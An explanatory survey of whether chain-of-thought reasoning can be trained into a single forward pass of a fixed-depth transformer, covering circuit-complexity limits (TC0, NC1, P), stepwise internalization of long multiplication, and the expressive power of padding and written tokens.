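# Which chains of thought can be trained into a single forward pass of a fixed-depth transformer

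## What does it mean to internalize a chain of thought, and where is the puzzle?

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Many models do better on hard problems if they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought (CoT), before answering. Internalizing a chain of thought means changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so that the model reaches the answer with fewer written steps or none.

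Researchers care about internalizing chains of thought partly because written steps are slow and expensive to generate. The steps are also the part of a model's reasoning that people can most easily read. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) treat the chain of thought as a good target for safety monitoring because long enough step-by-step computation has to pass through it. How much of this computation could be moved out of the text by training depends on what a model can do between one token and the next.

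### The forward pass

Essentially all large language models in use today are transformers. A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers of such a model, and it yields the next token. The model first turns each token of the input into a list of numbers; the length of that list is, roughly, the model's width. The lists then go through the layers in order. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, describe each layer as two blocks:

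- Attention moves information between positions in the text. For each position it computes a score against every earlier position (and itself), turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of what those positions hold.
- The feed-forward block, usually called the MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the list by a matrix, sets negative values to zero and multiplies by a second matrix.

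Each block adds its result to what the position already held. After the last layer, the model uses the numbers at the final position to choose the next token.

Within a layer, the computation at all positions can run at the same time. The layers themselves must run in order, because each uses the results of the one before, and nothing flows back to an earlier layer during the same pass. A model with 12 layers therefore gets 12 rounds of attention and MLP, whether the question is easy or hard. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a longer prompt makes the computation wider but not deeper, because it only adds positions side by side.

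Writing a token gets around this. The model appends the token to the text and runs again, and the new token enters at the first layer. If the token records a result from the last layer, the first layer of the next pass can build on it. A transformer has no other way to move information from late layers back to early ones.

To compute 12 × 34, a model that writes its steps might write 48 (12 × 4) and 360 (12 × 30) before it answers 408. When it adds them, both partial products are already tokens in its input, so it can use all its layers for the addition. A model that answers at once has to compute the partial products and add them inside its layers, or reach 408 by some other route. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (Deng, Prasad and colleagues, 2023) calls written reasoning "horizontal" and reasoning inside the layers "vertical".

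### A strict definition and a loose one

The most careful definition comes from Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*. Take a model with weights θ and let h_θ(x) be the token it produces in one pass on the prompt x. Now run the same model T times, appending each token to the text, and let P(h_θ)(x) be the last token, with everything written in between thrown away. New weights θ′ internalize this procedure if

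h_θ′(x) = P(h_θ)(x) for every prompt x,

and if the new model is faster. The second condition is easy to meet. If one pass over n tokens costs r(n), the old model needs at least r(n) + r(n+1) + … + r(n+T−1), and the new one needs r(n).

Under this definition, the old and new weights belong to the same kind of model, so training a different model to copy the answers is not internalization. The new model has to match the old model's answers even when they are wrong. Only the final answers have to match, so the new model can use a completely different method, and the old intermediate steps need not occur anywhere inside it.

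Tsilivis and colleagues add a looser version, which they say fits machine-learning practice better. It uses a distribution of prompts with correct answers and a measure of error, and requires only that the new model's average error be within some small ε of the old model's. This is a weak requirement, because two models that are each right 95% of the time satisfy it even if they fail on different prompts.

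The difference matters because trained models tend to meet the loose definition and miss the strict one. Tsilivis and colleagues trained small transformers to follow a system through a sequence of updates, then removed the written steps. Many of the resulting models were nearly perfect on new inputs from the training distribution, but on inputs drawn from a different distribution they did worse than models that still wrote their steps. The researchers conclude that their transformers fail to internalize in the strict sense. High accuracy on inputs like those in training therefore can't show whether a model has absorbed the whole procedure or only something that works on such inputs.

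It also matters for theory, because a theorem about transformers can refute a claim about every prompt of every length much more easily than a claim about average error on products of nine-digit numbers.

### Serial depth, circuits and four classes of problem

Adding up a bill with 1,000 items one at a time takes 999 additions in a row, each of which needs the running total from the one before. But the order of addition doesn't matter, so 500 people could each add a pair of items, 250 people could each add a pair of the results, and so on, reaching the total in ten rounds. Attention is even better suited to addition, since one layer can average over all positions at once, and the average times the number of items is the sum.

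Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and we want to know where it ends up after 1,000 instructions such as "swap the first cup and the fourth." Someone watching the table would follow the swaps in order, because each acts on the arrangement the previous one left. This method has a serial depth of 1,000, where serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. But ten rounds are enough here too, because two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement of the cups, which we can work out without knowing where the ball is. We can merge neighboring instructions in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on until one rearrangement remains.

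Theorists use circuits to define precisely how much serial work a *task* needs, whatever the method. A circuit is a loop-free network of simple gates that turns an input of 0s and 1s into an output. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe depth as the time the computation takes if every gate has its own processor. Since each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, theorists use a family of circuits, one for each input length, and study how size and depth grow with that length. Size must be limited, because otherwise a giant table with one entry for every possible input would solve any problem at a depth no greater than the input length. Usually, size may grow only polynomially with the input length n, like n² or n³ but not 2ⁿ.

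Besides AND, OR and NOT, some circuits have threshold gates, which output 1 if at least a given number of their inputs are 1. On the input 110011 a gate with threshold 3 outputs 1, because four of the bits are 1, and a gate with threshold 5 outputs 0. Four classes of problem come up again and again in the literature on transformers:

| Class | Definition (circuits of polynomial size) | Everyday example |
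|---|---|---|
| AC0 | fixed depth; AND, OR and NOT gates, with any number of inputs to an AND or OR | Is any seat on the plane still free? |
| TC0 | the same, plus threshold gates | Did more than half of the voters say yes? |
| NC1 | depth grows with the logarithm of the input length; gates have at most two inputs | Which cup hides the ball after a long list of swaps? |
| P | any problem that an ordinary algorithm solves in polynomial time | What is in the last cell of a spreadsheet whose formulas all refer to earlier cells? |

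One OR gate answers the question about the plane, and one threshold gate decides the vote. Without threshold gates, no fixed-depth circuits of polynomial size can decide the vote for every size of electorate, so TC0 is strictly larger than AC0. Tracking the cups is in NC1 because swaps can be merged. NC1 also contains every other task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do by reading its input once. According to *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025), nobody knows whether TC0 contains all of these tasks, but most theorists expect that it doesn't contain tracking five cups. The spreadsheet is an everyday version of the circuit value problem, evaluating a given circuit gate by gate, which *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists among the tasks that theorists believe to be inherently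 serial. Nobody has found a way to merge arbitrary formulas as one can merge swaps.

Each class contains the one above it in the table, though for P this holds only if a single simple program can write out the circuit for each input length. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) notes that without this condition, circuit families can even solve problems for which no algorithm exists. Many researchers conjecture that TC0 is smaller than NC1, but no one has proved it, so most claims that a task lies outside TC0 depend on an unproven assumption.

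### The puzzle

In 2024 Deng, Choi and Shieber, in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, trained GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, until it multiplied nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy and wrote none of the 246 tokens of working it had started out with. Count the layers. To write 246 tokens and then the first token of the answer, the model runs 247 passes, or 2,964 layers one after another. After the training it gets to that first token in 12. (Each further token of the answer still takes a pass of its own.)

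Yet Merrill and Sabharwal had proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and realistic numerical precision can compute in one pass only what TC0 circuits, which have fixed depth, can compute. He et al. define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that fixed-depth circuits can reach on it. They prove that if a transformer's chain of thought is replaced with something unrelated to the chain's content, the transformer's accuracy is at or below that ceiling, however it was trained. If the 246 tokens carried out serial computation that no fixed-depth circuit can do, no training method could have made them unnecessary.

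Both results hold, and they would conflict only if a long chain of written steps always required a lot of serial computation, at lengths where the theorems apply. This leaves three questions to ask about any particular task.

A long written solution is poor evidence that a task is serial. In 12 × 34, the partial products 48 and 360 don't depend on each other, and people write them in sequence because they can only write one thing at a time. Tasks can also be serial to different degrees. He et al. follow Li et al. in calling a task inherently serial if no fixed-depth circuits get *every* input right, and they distinguish this from the stronger case in which all such circuits fail on some constant fraction of inputs. On a task that is serial only in the first sense, a model without a chain of thought may still be right almost always. It could then internalize the task in the loose sense of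 Tsilivis et al. but not in the strict sense.

Even for a task that is serial in the harsher sense, the limit may not bind at realistic lengths. The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without end, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that transformers may solve such problems easily when the input is short. In *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) explain that many of the complexity classes become identical once input length is capped. A fixed number of passes also has a fixed total depth, so by the argument of He and colleagues, a model that always writes exactly 25 steps stays within TC0, and only a chain that grows with the input can go beyond it. The theorems alone therefore can't settle whether 25 swaps are too many for 12 layers. Strobl and colleagues defend the theory because the lengths people use in practice keep growing and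 some failures appear even on short inputs. They cite an earlier experiment in which transformers failed to learn parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, on strings of 2 to 50 symbols.

That example may point to a problem with training, though. Li and colleagues report that a single-layer transformer was enough for parity in their experiments, so the right weights exist and the earlier training had missed them. A task is expressible if some setting of the weights computes it, and learnable if training finds such a setting. An expressible task can still be very hard to learn. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies parity over a hidden subset of k positions, which log₂ k layers of its simplified transformer can compute. Gradient-based training on questions and answers alone, with any polynomial number of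 examples, does essentially no better than guessing. The same kind of model learns to give the answer in one pass if the training data show the intermediate steps at first and then remove them in stages. A failure of direct training, which uses only questions and answers, is therefore weak evidence that a task needs more layers than the model has.

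## How were the written steps of multiplication trained away?

In stepwise internalization, Deng, Choi and Shieber train a model to write out its working in full, then delete the working a few tokens at a time while training continues, until only the question and the answer are left.

Stepwise internalization, which needs just one model, replaced a more complicated method from 2023. Deng and colleagues had trained a teacher model that wrote its steps, a second network that predicted some of the teacher's internal states from the question, and a student that turned those predicted states into an answer. With the 2023 method, GPT-2 Medium got 96% of five-digit products right, but GPT-2 Small got only 10%.

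### The written solution

Carries in a sum move from the ones digit upward, while a language model writes left to right, so the researchers reversed the digits of every number. The question 12 × 34 becomes 2 1 × 4 3. The working is 8 4 + 0 6 3, which stands for 48 + 360, and the answer is 8 0 4.

Longer problems also need running sums. *Internalize CoT Step by Step*, the code repository for the 2024 paper, gives a four-digit example, 3719 × 3349. With the digits back in their usual order, the working is:

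- 3719 × 9 = 33471
- 3719 × 40 = 148760, running sum 182231
- 3719 × 300 = 1115700, running sum 1297931
- 3719 × 3000 = 11157000

The answer, 12454931, is the last running sum plus the last partial product. Counting plus signs and brackets, the working takes 46 tokens. For two numbers of N digits this format takes 3N² + N − 6 tokens, which matches the 74, 148 and 246 tokens that Deng and colleagues report for five, seven and nine digits. (When they discuss training costs they write that the chain grows exponentially with N, but the growth is quadratic.)

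Each running sum depends on the one before it, whereas the partial products can be computed independently of each other. As written, the solution to a nine-digit problem contains eight additions in a row, each of numbers with ten or more digits.

### Deleting it token by token

Let x be the question, z₁ to z_m the tokens of the working, and y the answer. At the start, training adjusts the weights θ to minimize

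−log P_θ(y, z₁, …, z_m | x).

This adds up a penalty for every token of the working and the answer. The penalty is small if the model gives the correct token a high probability, given everything before it. Once s tokens are gone, the loss is

−log P_θ(y, z_{s+1}, …, z_m | x).

Deleting the tokens removes them from the text entirely, so the model no longer generates them and can no longer attend to them.

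The working for 12 × 34 is 48 + 360, written as six tokens with the units digit of each number first. Training removes these tokens one at a time from the start, so each stage is only slightly harder than the one before. After one deletion, the model has to begin with the 4 of 48 without having written the 8. After three, 48 and the plus sign are gone, and the model still writes 360 but has to compute the 48 inside its layers to reach 408. After six, it writes the answer directly after the question.

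A fixed schedule decides when tokens go:

s(t) = ⌊Δ · t / T⌋

Here t counts training steps, T is the number of steps in an epoch (one pass through the training data), and Δ is the number of tokens to remove per epoch. For multiplication the researchers set Δ to 8. With 808,000 examples in batches of 32, an epoch has 25,250 steps, so a token is removed about every 3,150 steps. Removing all 246 tokens of a nine-digit solution takes almost 31 epochs.

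Training was unstable even at this pace, so Deng and colleagues added two remedies. One involves the optimizer, AdamW, which uses gradients to update the weights. AdamW scales its updates using a running record of how large recent gradients were. Deleting a token changes the loss abruptly and makes this record misleading, so the researchers reset it after each deletion.

The other remedy, removal smoothing, occasionally deletes more tokens than scheduled, which gives the model a little practice at the next stage before that stage starts. The number of extra tokens, o, is random, with probability proportional to e^(−λo). At the paper's setting of λ = 4, removal smoothing deletes extra tokens 2% of the time.

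### Which parts of the recipe mattered?

To find out which parts of the training recipe were necessary, the researchers changed them one at a time on seven-digit multiplication, where the written steps take up 148 tokens. With the full recipe, accuracy briefly fell to zero during training and then recovered. With the altered versions, accuracy also dropped but did not fully recover.

- Without removal smoothing, accuracy fell to zero when about 50 tokens were gone.
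- Without the optimizer reset, it fell to zero at around 100.
- With 16 tokens removed per epoch instead of 8, training failed to converge.
- With tokens removed from the right end of the working instead of the left, the model did much worse.

Deng and colleagues offer a guess about the last result. The final tokens of the working depend on the earlier ones. If training removes the final tokens first, the model has to do their computation in the few positions between the end of the remaining working and the answer. Tokens at the beginning depend mostly on the question, so the model can spread their computation over all the positions of the input.

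The evidence for each ingredient is weak because the comparison has only one curve per variant, and results in this kind of training depend heavily on luck. On nine-digit multiplication, two runs of the full recipe differed only in their random seed, yet one solved the task after all the chain-of-thought tokens were removed and the other failed. Tsilivis and colleagues, who used left removal on their state-tracking tasks, ran each configuration with 30 seeds and found that runs either reached solid accuracy or did no better than chance. They therefore report how often training succeeds instead of average accuracy. The success rate would be a better measure for multiplication too.

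### Accuracy and speed

The main experiments used a separate GPT-2 Small model for each number of digits and a test set of 1,000 problems. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

| Digits | Tokens of working | With written steps | Direct training | Distillation (2023 method) | Stepwise internalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 46 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 5 × 5 | 74 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
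| 7 × 7 | 148 | 1.00 | 0.00 | not reported | 0.95 |
| 9 × 9 | 246 | 1.00 | 0.00 | not reported | 0.99 |

On nine-digit multiplication, the internalized model was 11 times as fast as the model that wrote its steps. It can't have memorized the answers, because the training data covered roughly one in a trillion of the 8 × 10¹⁷ or so pairs of nine-digit numbers. The higher score on nine digits than on five or seven is probably due to differences between runs, since the code repository lists a five-digit model with an accuracy of 1.00.

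The nine-digit model scored 0.99 against 1.00, so it internalized its working in the loose sense but not in the strict one. The problems were synthetic, and both factors always had exactly the number of digits the model had trained on, so we can't tell from the nine-digit scores whether the same model could multiply a nine-digit number by a three-digit one. The only algorithm tested was long multiplication, in a format where the question determines every token of the working. The researchers also tried a layout that adds the partial products in a binary tree instead of keeping a running sum, and it reached 0.95 on nine digits.

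Direct training can also work better than the table suggests. Deng and colleagues cite MathGLM, a model with 2 billion weights (GPT-2 Small has 117 million) that reached 0.90 accuracy on five-digit multiplication without any written steps. So the zeros in the table show what GPT-2 Small learned from this particular data. Why it learned so poorly is discussed below.

### Eleven digits

The method failed on eleven-digit multiplication, where the written steps take 368 tokens by the formula above. As training removed more of these tokens, the model got faster but less accurate, and its accuracy was zero once they were all gone. A model saved partway through training still had an accuracy of 0.74 and ran about four times as fast as one that wrote out every step. The binary-tree layout also failed on eleven digits.

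The researchers attribute this to the model's limited capacity. That may be right, but their review of earlier work gives a reason for doubt. It describes an experiment in which GPT-2 Small learned multiplication of up to 14 digits without intermediate steps, from data that mixed shorter and longer problems. If a model of this size can multiply 14-digit numbers, it isn't too small for 11-digit ones, and the obstacle is more likely the training. The researchers also mention that longer chains take more epochs to remove. At 8 tokens per epoch, 368 tokens need 46 epochs, and they capped every run at 200 epochs or 24 hours, whichever came first.

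For an online demo, the researchers later trained a single GPT-2 on problems with different numbers of digits. The demo accepts factors of up to 20 digits, but the repository lists no accuracy for factors longer than 11 digits. It includes training data for every length up to 20 digits so that others can try training on longer problems.

### A smaller replication

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest case in which stepwise internalization works and direct training doesn't. They chose four-digit multiplication and a transformer with 2 layers and 4 attention heads (a head is one of several attention computations that run in parallel within a layer). Unlike GPT-2 Small, which was pretrained on ordinary text, this model started from random weights. It trained on 80,800 examples, a tenth of the earlier number, and 8 more tokens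 of the written steps were removed each epoch. After 13 epochs it got all 1,000 test problems right.

The same model trained directly got about 1% of the problems right. It predicted about 81% of individual digits correctly, and this didn't improve even after 60 epochs. A model with 12 layers and 8 heads did no better.

This result is a useful confirmation, but not an independent one, because Deng and Shieber co-wrote the paper. It shows that the method doesn't depend on anything GPT-2 had learned beforehand. It also makes the method's success more puzzling, because training cut the computation before the first answer token from 94 layers in sequence to two. The section on why multiplication fits into a fixed number of layers covers what those two layers compute.

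### Does the removal have to be gradual?

Deleting tokens one by one is slow, but the ablation with 16 tokens per epoch suggests that deleting them faster is risky. It is less clear whether this is true of internalization in general.

Huang and colleagues use a faster schedule for their hidden-parity task. The written steps combine the relevant bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Each stage of training deletes a whole level of this tree. With 16 hidden positions, the first stage deletes eight results, the second deletes four, and so on, so training takes 4 stages instead of the 15 needed to remove one step at a time. Each level matches one layer of the model, which gives the model a natural place to compute that level once its steps are no longer written.

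Their proof covers a simplified transformer and one task. Long multiplication with a running sum has no levels to delete, but the binary-tree layout does. Deng and colleagues tried that layout with their usual schedule, so it is still untested whether deleting the tree level by level would get GPT-2 Small past nine digits.

In one experiment, Tsilivis and colleagues trained a transformer without a schedule for gradually removing steps. They used counting tasks, where the model adds up a sequence of numbers and gives the remainder after division by some n. The training data mixed examples with every length of working, from none to complete, and each example included a hint about how long the response should be. Models could learn from this mixture to answer at once or write out every step, depending on the hint. Gradual removal therefore isn't always necessary. On these tasks, it was enough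 that the training data included easier versions of the problem, with written steps, along with the hard version without them.

Written steps may not be necessary for shorter multiplication problems. *Seq-VCR* (2024) reports 99.2% accuracy on four-digit products for a GPT-2 Small that never trained on intermediate steps. The method adds a training penalty that keeps the middle layers from representing different inputs too similarly, and it puts two "pause" tokens, which carry no information, before the answer. The penalty alone raised accuracy from 25% to 52%. The penalty and pause tokens together also solved five-digit multiplication.

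### Beyond multiplication

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Deng and colleagues' method brought Mistral 7B to an accuracy of 0.51 without written steps, against 0.68 with them. This gap is much larger than the one for nine-digit multiplication, even though a typical GSM8K solution is only about 20 tokens long, so the number of written steps is a poor guide to how hard they are to internalize. Unlike the multiplication problems, a word problem can have several correct solutions, and the model also has to work out from the text which operations to perform. Tsilivis and colleagues note that other researchers have had mixed results internalizing more sophisticated reasoning, and that one group found the internalized reasoning can overfit to specific patterns.

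## What can a fixed-depth transformer compute in one forward pass?

Training can find a one-pass method for a task only if some setting of the model's weights implements one. Theorists have proved that if the number of layers is fixed, the width grows at most polynomially with the input length n, and the numbers inside the model have on the order of log n bits, then one forward pass can compute only functions in TC0, whatever the weights. TC0 is the class of functions computed by fixed-depth, polynomial-size threshold circuits.

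Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021), in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*, proved an early version of this result for an idealized kind of attention. Merrill and Sabharwal then extended it to any kind of attention. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC0.

### Turning a transformer into a circuit

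Merrill and Sabharwal prove the limit by building, for each input length n, a threshold circuit that simulates the transformer layer by layer. Almost everything in a layer is a function of only a few bits, and a circuit can compute such a function as a lookup table. A function of c · log₂ n bits has n^c possible inputs, so its table has polynomial size. The circuit negates each bit, uses one AND gate to recognize each possible input, and uses one OR gate per output bit to collect the inputs for which that bit is 1. This takes depth 3, however complicated the function is.

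Attention is the exception, because it adds up contributions from all n positions, which together have too many bits for a table. Threshold gates can compute this sum. For example, we can count the 1s among n bits using n gates with thresholds 1 through n. If k of the bits are 1, exactly the first k gates output 1. Carries make numbers with many digits harder to add, but a classical result shows that threshold circuits can add n of them in a fixed depth. Merrill and Sabharwal write this depth as d⊕.

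The circuit for one layer then has five stages:

1. For every pair of positions, compute the attention score from the two vectors. This is a table of depth 3, with n² copies side by side for each attention head.
2. For each position, add up its scores to get a total. This is a long sum of depth d⊕.
3. Divide each score by the total and multiply the result by the vector at the other position (depth 3).
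4. Add up these weighted vectors (depth d⊕).
5. Combine the output of all heads with what the position already held, including the work of the MLP (depth 3).

Each layer therefore adds 9 + 2d⊕ to the circuit's depth, and turning the input tokens into vectors adds another 3. A 12-layer transformer becomes a circuit of depth 111 + 24d⊕. The input length n doesn't appear in this expression, so a longer input makes the circuit larger but not deeper.

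The resulting circuits would be too large to use in practice. A vector of 500 16-bit numbers has 8,000 bits, so its table would need 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ rows. The size still counts as polynomial because c stays fixed as n grows. The proof shows how depth scales with input length, but not whether a small circuit could replace a particular model.

### Changing the assumptions

What a fixed-depth transformer can compute depends most on the assumed precision of its numbers. With log₂ n bits, a number can point to any position in an input of length n, and with a few times as many bits it can point to several. It can't hold the whole input, so the layers have to spread the computation over many positions. Merrill and colleagues show that if the numbers are fractions of unlimited length, attention can pack the entire input into one position, much as 0.1101 encodes the string 1101, and the next block can then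 apply its function to all of it at once. If that block could compute any function whose output isn't much longer than its input, which real MLPs can't, such transformers could recognize every formal language, including ones that no algorithm can decide.

Actual models use 16 or 32 bits per number no matter how long the input is. Li and colleagues prove that with constant precision, one pass can compute only functions in AC0, the circuit class without threshold gates. For long enough inputs, such a model can't count the 1s or even tell whether their number is odd.

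Li and colleagues analyze how a computer with limited precision adds a long list of numbers. It keeps a running total and rounds after every addition, so the total can take only a fixed number of values and the process is a finite-state machine. This machine preserves order, meaning that if one total is at least as large as another, it still is after we add the same number to both. Parity needs a machine that reverses order, because reading a 1 turns even into odd and odd into even. They prove that order-preserving machines can't count in this way, and that AC0 circuits can therefore simulate them.

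The TC0 limit seems more realistic than AC0 for a real model with inputs of about a million tokens, though the choice isn't obvious. Identifying a position in a text of that length takes 20 bits, and a vector of several hundred 16-bit numbers holds far more than that. Most of the literature also uses TC0.

Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer adds all the numbers exactly and rounds once at the end. Real hardware rounds as it goes, so the order of addition matters. If we keep two significant digits, (100 + 4) + 4 gives 100, because 104 rounds to 100 both times, but 100 + (4 + 4) gives 110. The proof that threshold circuits can add long lists relies on the order not mattering. Li and colleagues show that the TC0 limit still holds for logarithmic precision with rounding after each step, but only for fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point. They leave the question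 open for floating-point numbers, which real models use.

The kind of attention also affects what a transformer can compute. In hard attention, each position attends to exactly one position, and earlier work had shown that transformers using it can compute only functions in AC0. Merrill and colleagues studied saturated attention, which spreads its weight evenly over all positions that tie for the highest score. A saturated head can average a string of 0s and 1s, and comparing the average with one half gives the majority, which AC0 circuits cannot compute. In their experiments, transformers also learned to compute majority.

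The limit applies only to models with a fixed number of layers, so a model that repeats layers more often as its input grows can exceed it. It also covers only a single forward pass, and Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a model that reads its own earlier output falls outside their setup.

### Can one pass do everything in TC0?

Li and colleagues prove that transformers with a fixed number of layers, polynomial width and logarithmic precision can compute in one pass exactly the tasks in TC0, so they reach the upper limit. With constant precision, they can compute exactly the tasks in AC0.

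This converse theorem allows the width to grow with the input length and the weights to be completely different for each input length. The large width is necessary, since Li and colleagues also prove that transformers whose width grows only like log n can compute strictly less. The number of layers is fixed for each task but can be arbitrarily large.

An earlier construction by Merrill and Sabharwal gives a sense of how many layers might be necessary. They put a description of a threshold circuit and its input into the prompt, and show that a transformer with 2d layers can evaluate any such circuit of depth d. Each level of the circuit takes two layers. In the first, every token that stands for a wire looks up the value of the gate it comes from. In the second, every gate token averages over its incoming wires to get the fraction that are 1, and compares this with the gate's threshold. Attention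 followed by a comparison is roughly a threshold gate, which helps explain why this class fits transformers so well.

With this construction, a 12-layer model can evaluate circuits of depth six. A task that needs circuits of depth 100 is still in TC0, but the construction would need 200 layers to compute it. So if a task is in TC0, some transformer can absorb its chain of thought, but that transformer may need more layers than GPT-2 Small's 12.

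### Blank tokens add room but no depth

Appending blank tokens, such as a row of dots, to the question gives a model more computation without making it write anything. Researchers call these padding, filler or pause tokens. Since the model doesn't have to generate them, it can process them all in the same pass as the question.

Suppose we have a list of n numbers and want to know whether more than half of all pairs add up to 10. There are n² pairs but only n positions, and a position in a model of fixed width can't store the results for n different pairs. If we add n² blank tokens, each pair gets its own position. One or two layers can fetch the two numbers and check their sum, and another can average the results over all the blanks. For a list of 1,000 numbers, this would take a million blank tokens.

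Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, prove a formal version of this idea. Every task in TC0 has a logical formula that describes it, built from statements about all positions, some position or most pairs of positions. If the formula uses k variables, then for an input of length n, n^k blank tokens provide one position for each assignment of the variables, and each layer evaluates one level of the formula. With polynomially many blanks, a transformer of fixed depth and width can compute everything in TC0. It can't compute anything outside TC0, because the blanks only add positions that are processed in parallel. The theorem assumes slightly idealized attention and normalization.

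*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for models whose width grows like log n. With constant precision, such models can compute only part of AC0 without pause tokens, and all of it with polynomially many. With logarithmic precision, pause tokens raise their expressivity to TC0. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that these results for padded transformers depend on precision and depth, and hardly on finer choices in how theorists define the model.

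London and Kanade also trained two-layer transformers on parity. The models learned it with pause tokens and appeared unable to learn it without them. Since Li and colleagues got a single layer to compute parity, the failure without pause tokens probably has more to do with training than with what two layers can express.

Blank tokens thus help only if a model lacks space for its computation. They can't replace a chain of thought whose steps depend on one another. Li and colleagues use this to explain an older experiment in which a language model was prompted to write only dots, one for each token the solution would have needed, and did no better than when it answered directly. Their explanation fits the result, but a model never trained with dots may simply have had no method for using them. The theorems also don't explain why two pause tokens helped GPT-2 Small with four-digit multiplication,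 because they concern numbers of blanks that grow with the input.

### What do written tokens add?

A written token, unlike a blank one, can carry a result from the last layer back to the first. Li and colleagues use this to make a transformer evaluate a circuit one gate at a time. For the circuit "(not A) and B", with A = 0 and B = 1, the model first writes 1, the value of "not A". On the next pass, attention fetches this 1 and the value of B, and the MLP combines them into 1. The position encoding, which marks where each token is, also stores the circuit's wiring. T written tokens are therefore enough to evaluate any circuit with T gates, even if the gates form a single chain.

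How much a model gains depends on how the number of written tokens grows with the input length n:

| Tokens written before the answer | What a fixed-depth transformer can compute | How the proof works |
|---|---|---|
| none | TC0 | a circuit copies each layer |
| about log n | still TC0 | a circuit tries every possible chain at once |
| about n | everything a finite-state machine can do, and more | each token records the machine's current state |
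| polynomial in n | exactly P | each token records one step of an algorithm |

The result for log n tokens comes from Li and colleagues. Suppose the model writes only 0s and 1s, so ten tokens can form 1,024 chains. A circuit can test all of these in parallel, checking whether the model would have written each token given the ones before it. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs that chain's answer. With log₂ n tokens there are only n chains to test, so the circuit has polynomial size and fixed depth. Testing every chain of 246 tokens this way would take about 10⁷⁴ copies of the checking circuit.

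Together with the converse theorem, this implies that any fixed-depth transformer that uses fixed-point numbers of logarithmic precision and writes about log n tokens before it answers can be replaced by another fixed-depth transformer that gives the same answers in one pass. This guarantees internalization only in a loose sense, because the new transformer may need more layers and much more width. It also leaves open whether training would find the new weights.

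Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, had proved a looser limit for a logarithmic number of tokens, and reported knowing of no concrete problem that so few tokens would help solve. They found a substantial gain at about n tokens. To follow a ball under five cups through n swaps, the model writes the ball's position after each swap. At each step, the latest token holds the current position, attention fetches the next swap from the question, and the MLP looks up where the ball goes. The same method works for any machine with a fixed number of states. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, as most theorists believe, a fixed-depth transformer can't simulate every such machine in one pass.

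The difficult part of this method is finding the right swap. After writing t tokens, the model has to fetch instruction t + 1 from a list that may be thousands long. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the model counts the tokens it has written and converts the count into a unit vector with few entries. It does the same with the position of each instruction. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 only if the two numbers are equal, so attention can pick out the matching instruction.

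Transformers that write a polynomial number of tokens can run any polynomial-time algorithm. Merrill and Sabharwal show this by simulating a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes one cell of a tape at a time. Copying out the tape at every step would take far too long, so the transformer writes one token per step, recording only what changed: the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To read a cell, the transformer adds up all the moves so far to find the machine's position, then looks up the last symbol written there.

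The transformer can't go beyond P either, because a polynomial number of passes takes an ordinary computer only polynomial time. For t(n) written tokens, Merrill and Sabharwal's general result is

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n).

Here CoT(t(n)) is the set of tasks a transformer can do with t(n) tokens, TIME(t(n)) is the set of tasks a Turing machine can do in a number of steps proportional to t(n), and SPACE is defined the same way for memory. So a transformer with about n tokens can do any task a Turing machine can do in n steps, but no task that requires much more than n cells of memory.

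The constructions need attention that splits its weight evenly among the best matches, tokens that can't attend to themselves, and a small change to how the model normalizes its vectors. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that their results about what models can compute don't show that models can learn to compute it.

### Do the gains survive on longer inputs?

Transformers are trained on chains up to some length, but users want them to handle longer ones. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) prove that, in an idealized model of learning, a transformer that generalizes in this way can solve only problems in TC0, however many tokens it writes. The result assumes a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings.

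C-RASP is a small programming language for describing what transformers do. Its programs can count how many earlier positions hold a certain symbol, compare and add such counts, and look back a fixed distance. According to earlier research, if a task has a C-RASP program, an idealized learner trained on short inputs will also get long ones right. Experimental results have mostly been consistent with this.

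A C-RASP program can decide parity with written steps. For the input 1101, it writes "even, odd, even, odd", and the last word is the answer. The chain has one more word than the input has 1s. The input 0111 produces the same chain because the program uses only the number of 1s.

The proof generalizes this observation. Suppose Alice has the input and Bob has to write the chain of thought. Since the program depends on the input only through a fixed number of counts, Alice only needs to send Bob these counts. Each is at most n, so her message has on the order of log n bits. It determines everything Bob will write, however many steps he takes. A threshold circuit can compute the counts and then look up Bob's final answer in a table with one row per possible message, so the whole procedure is in TC0.

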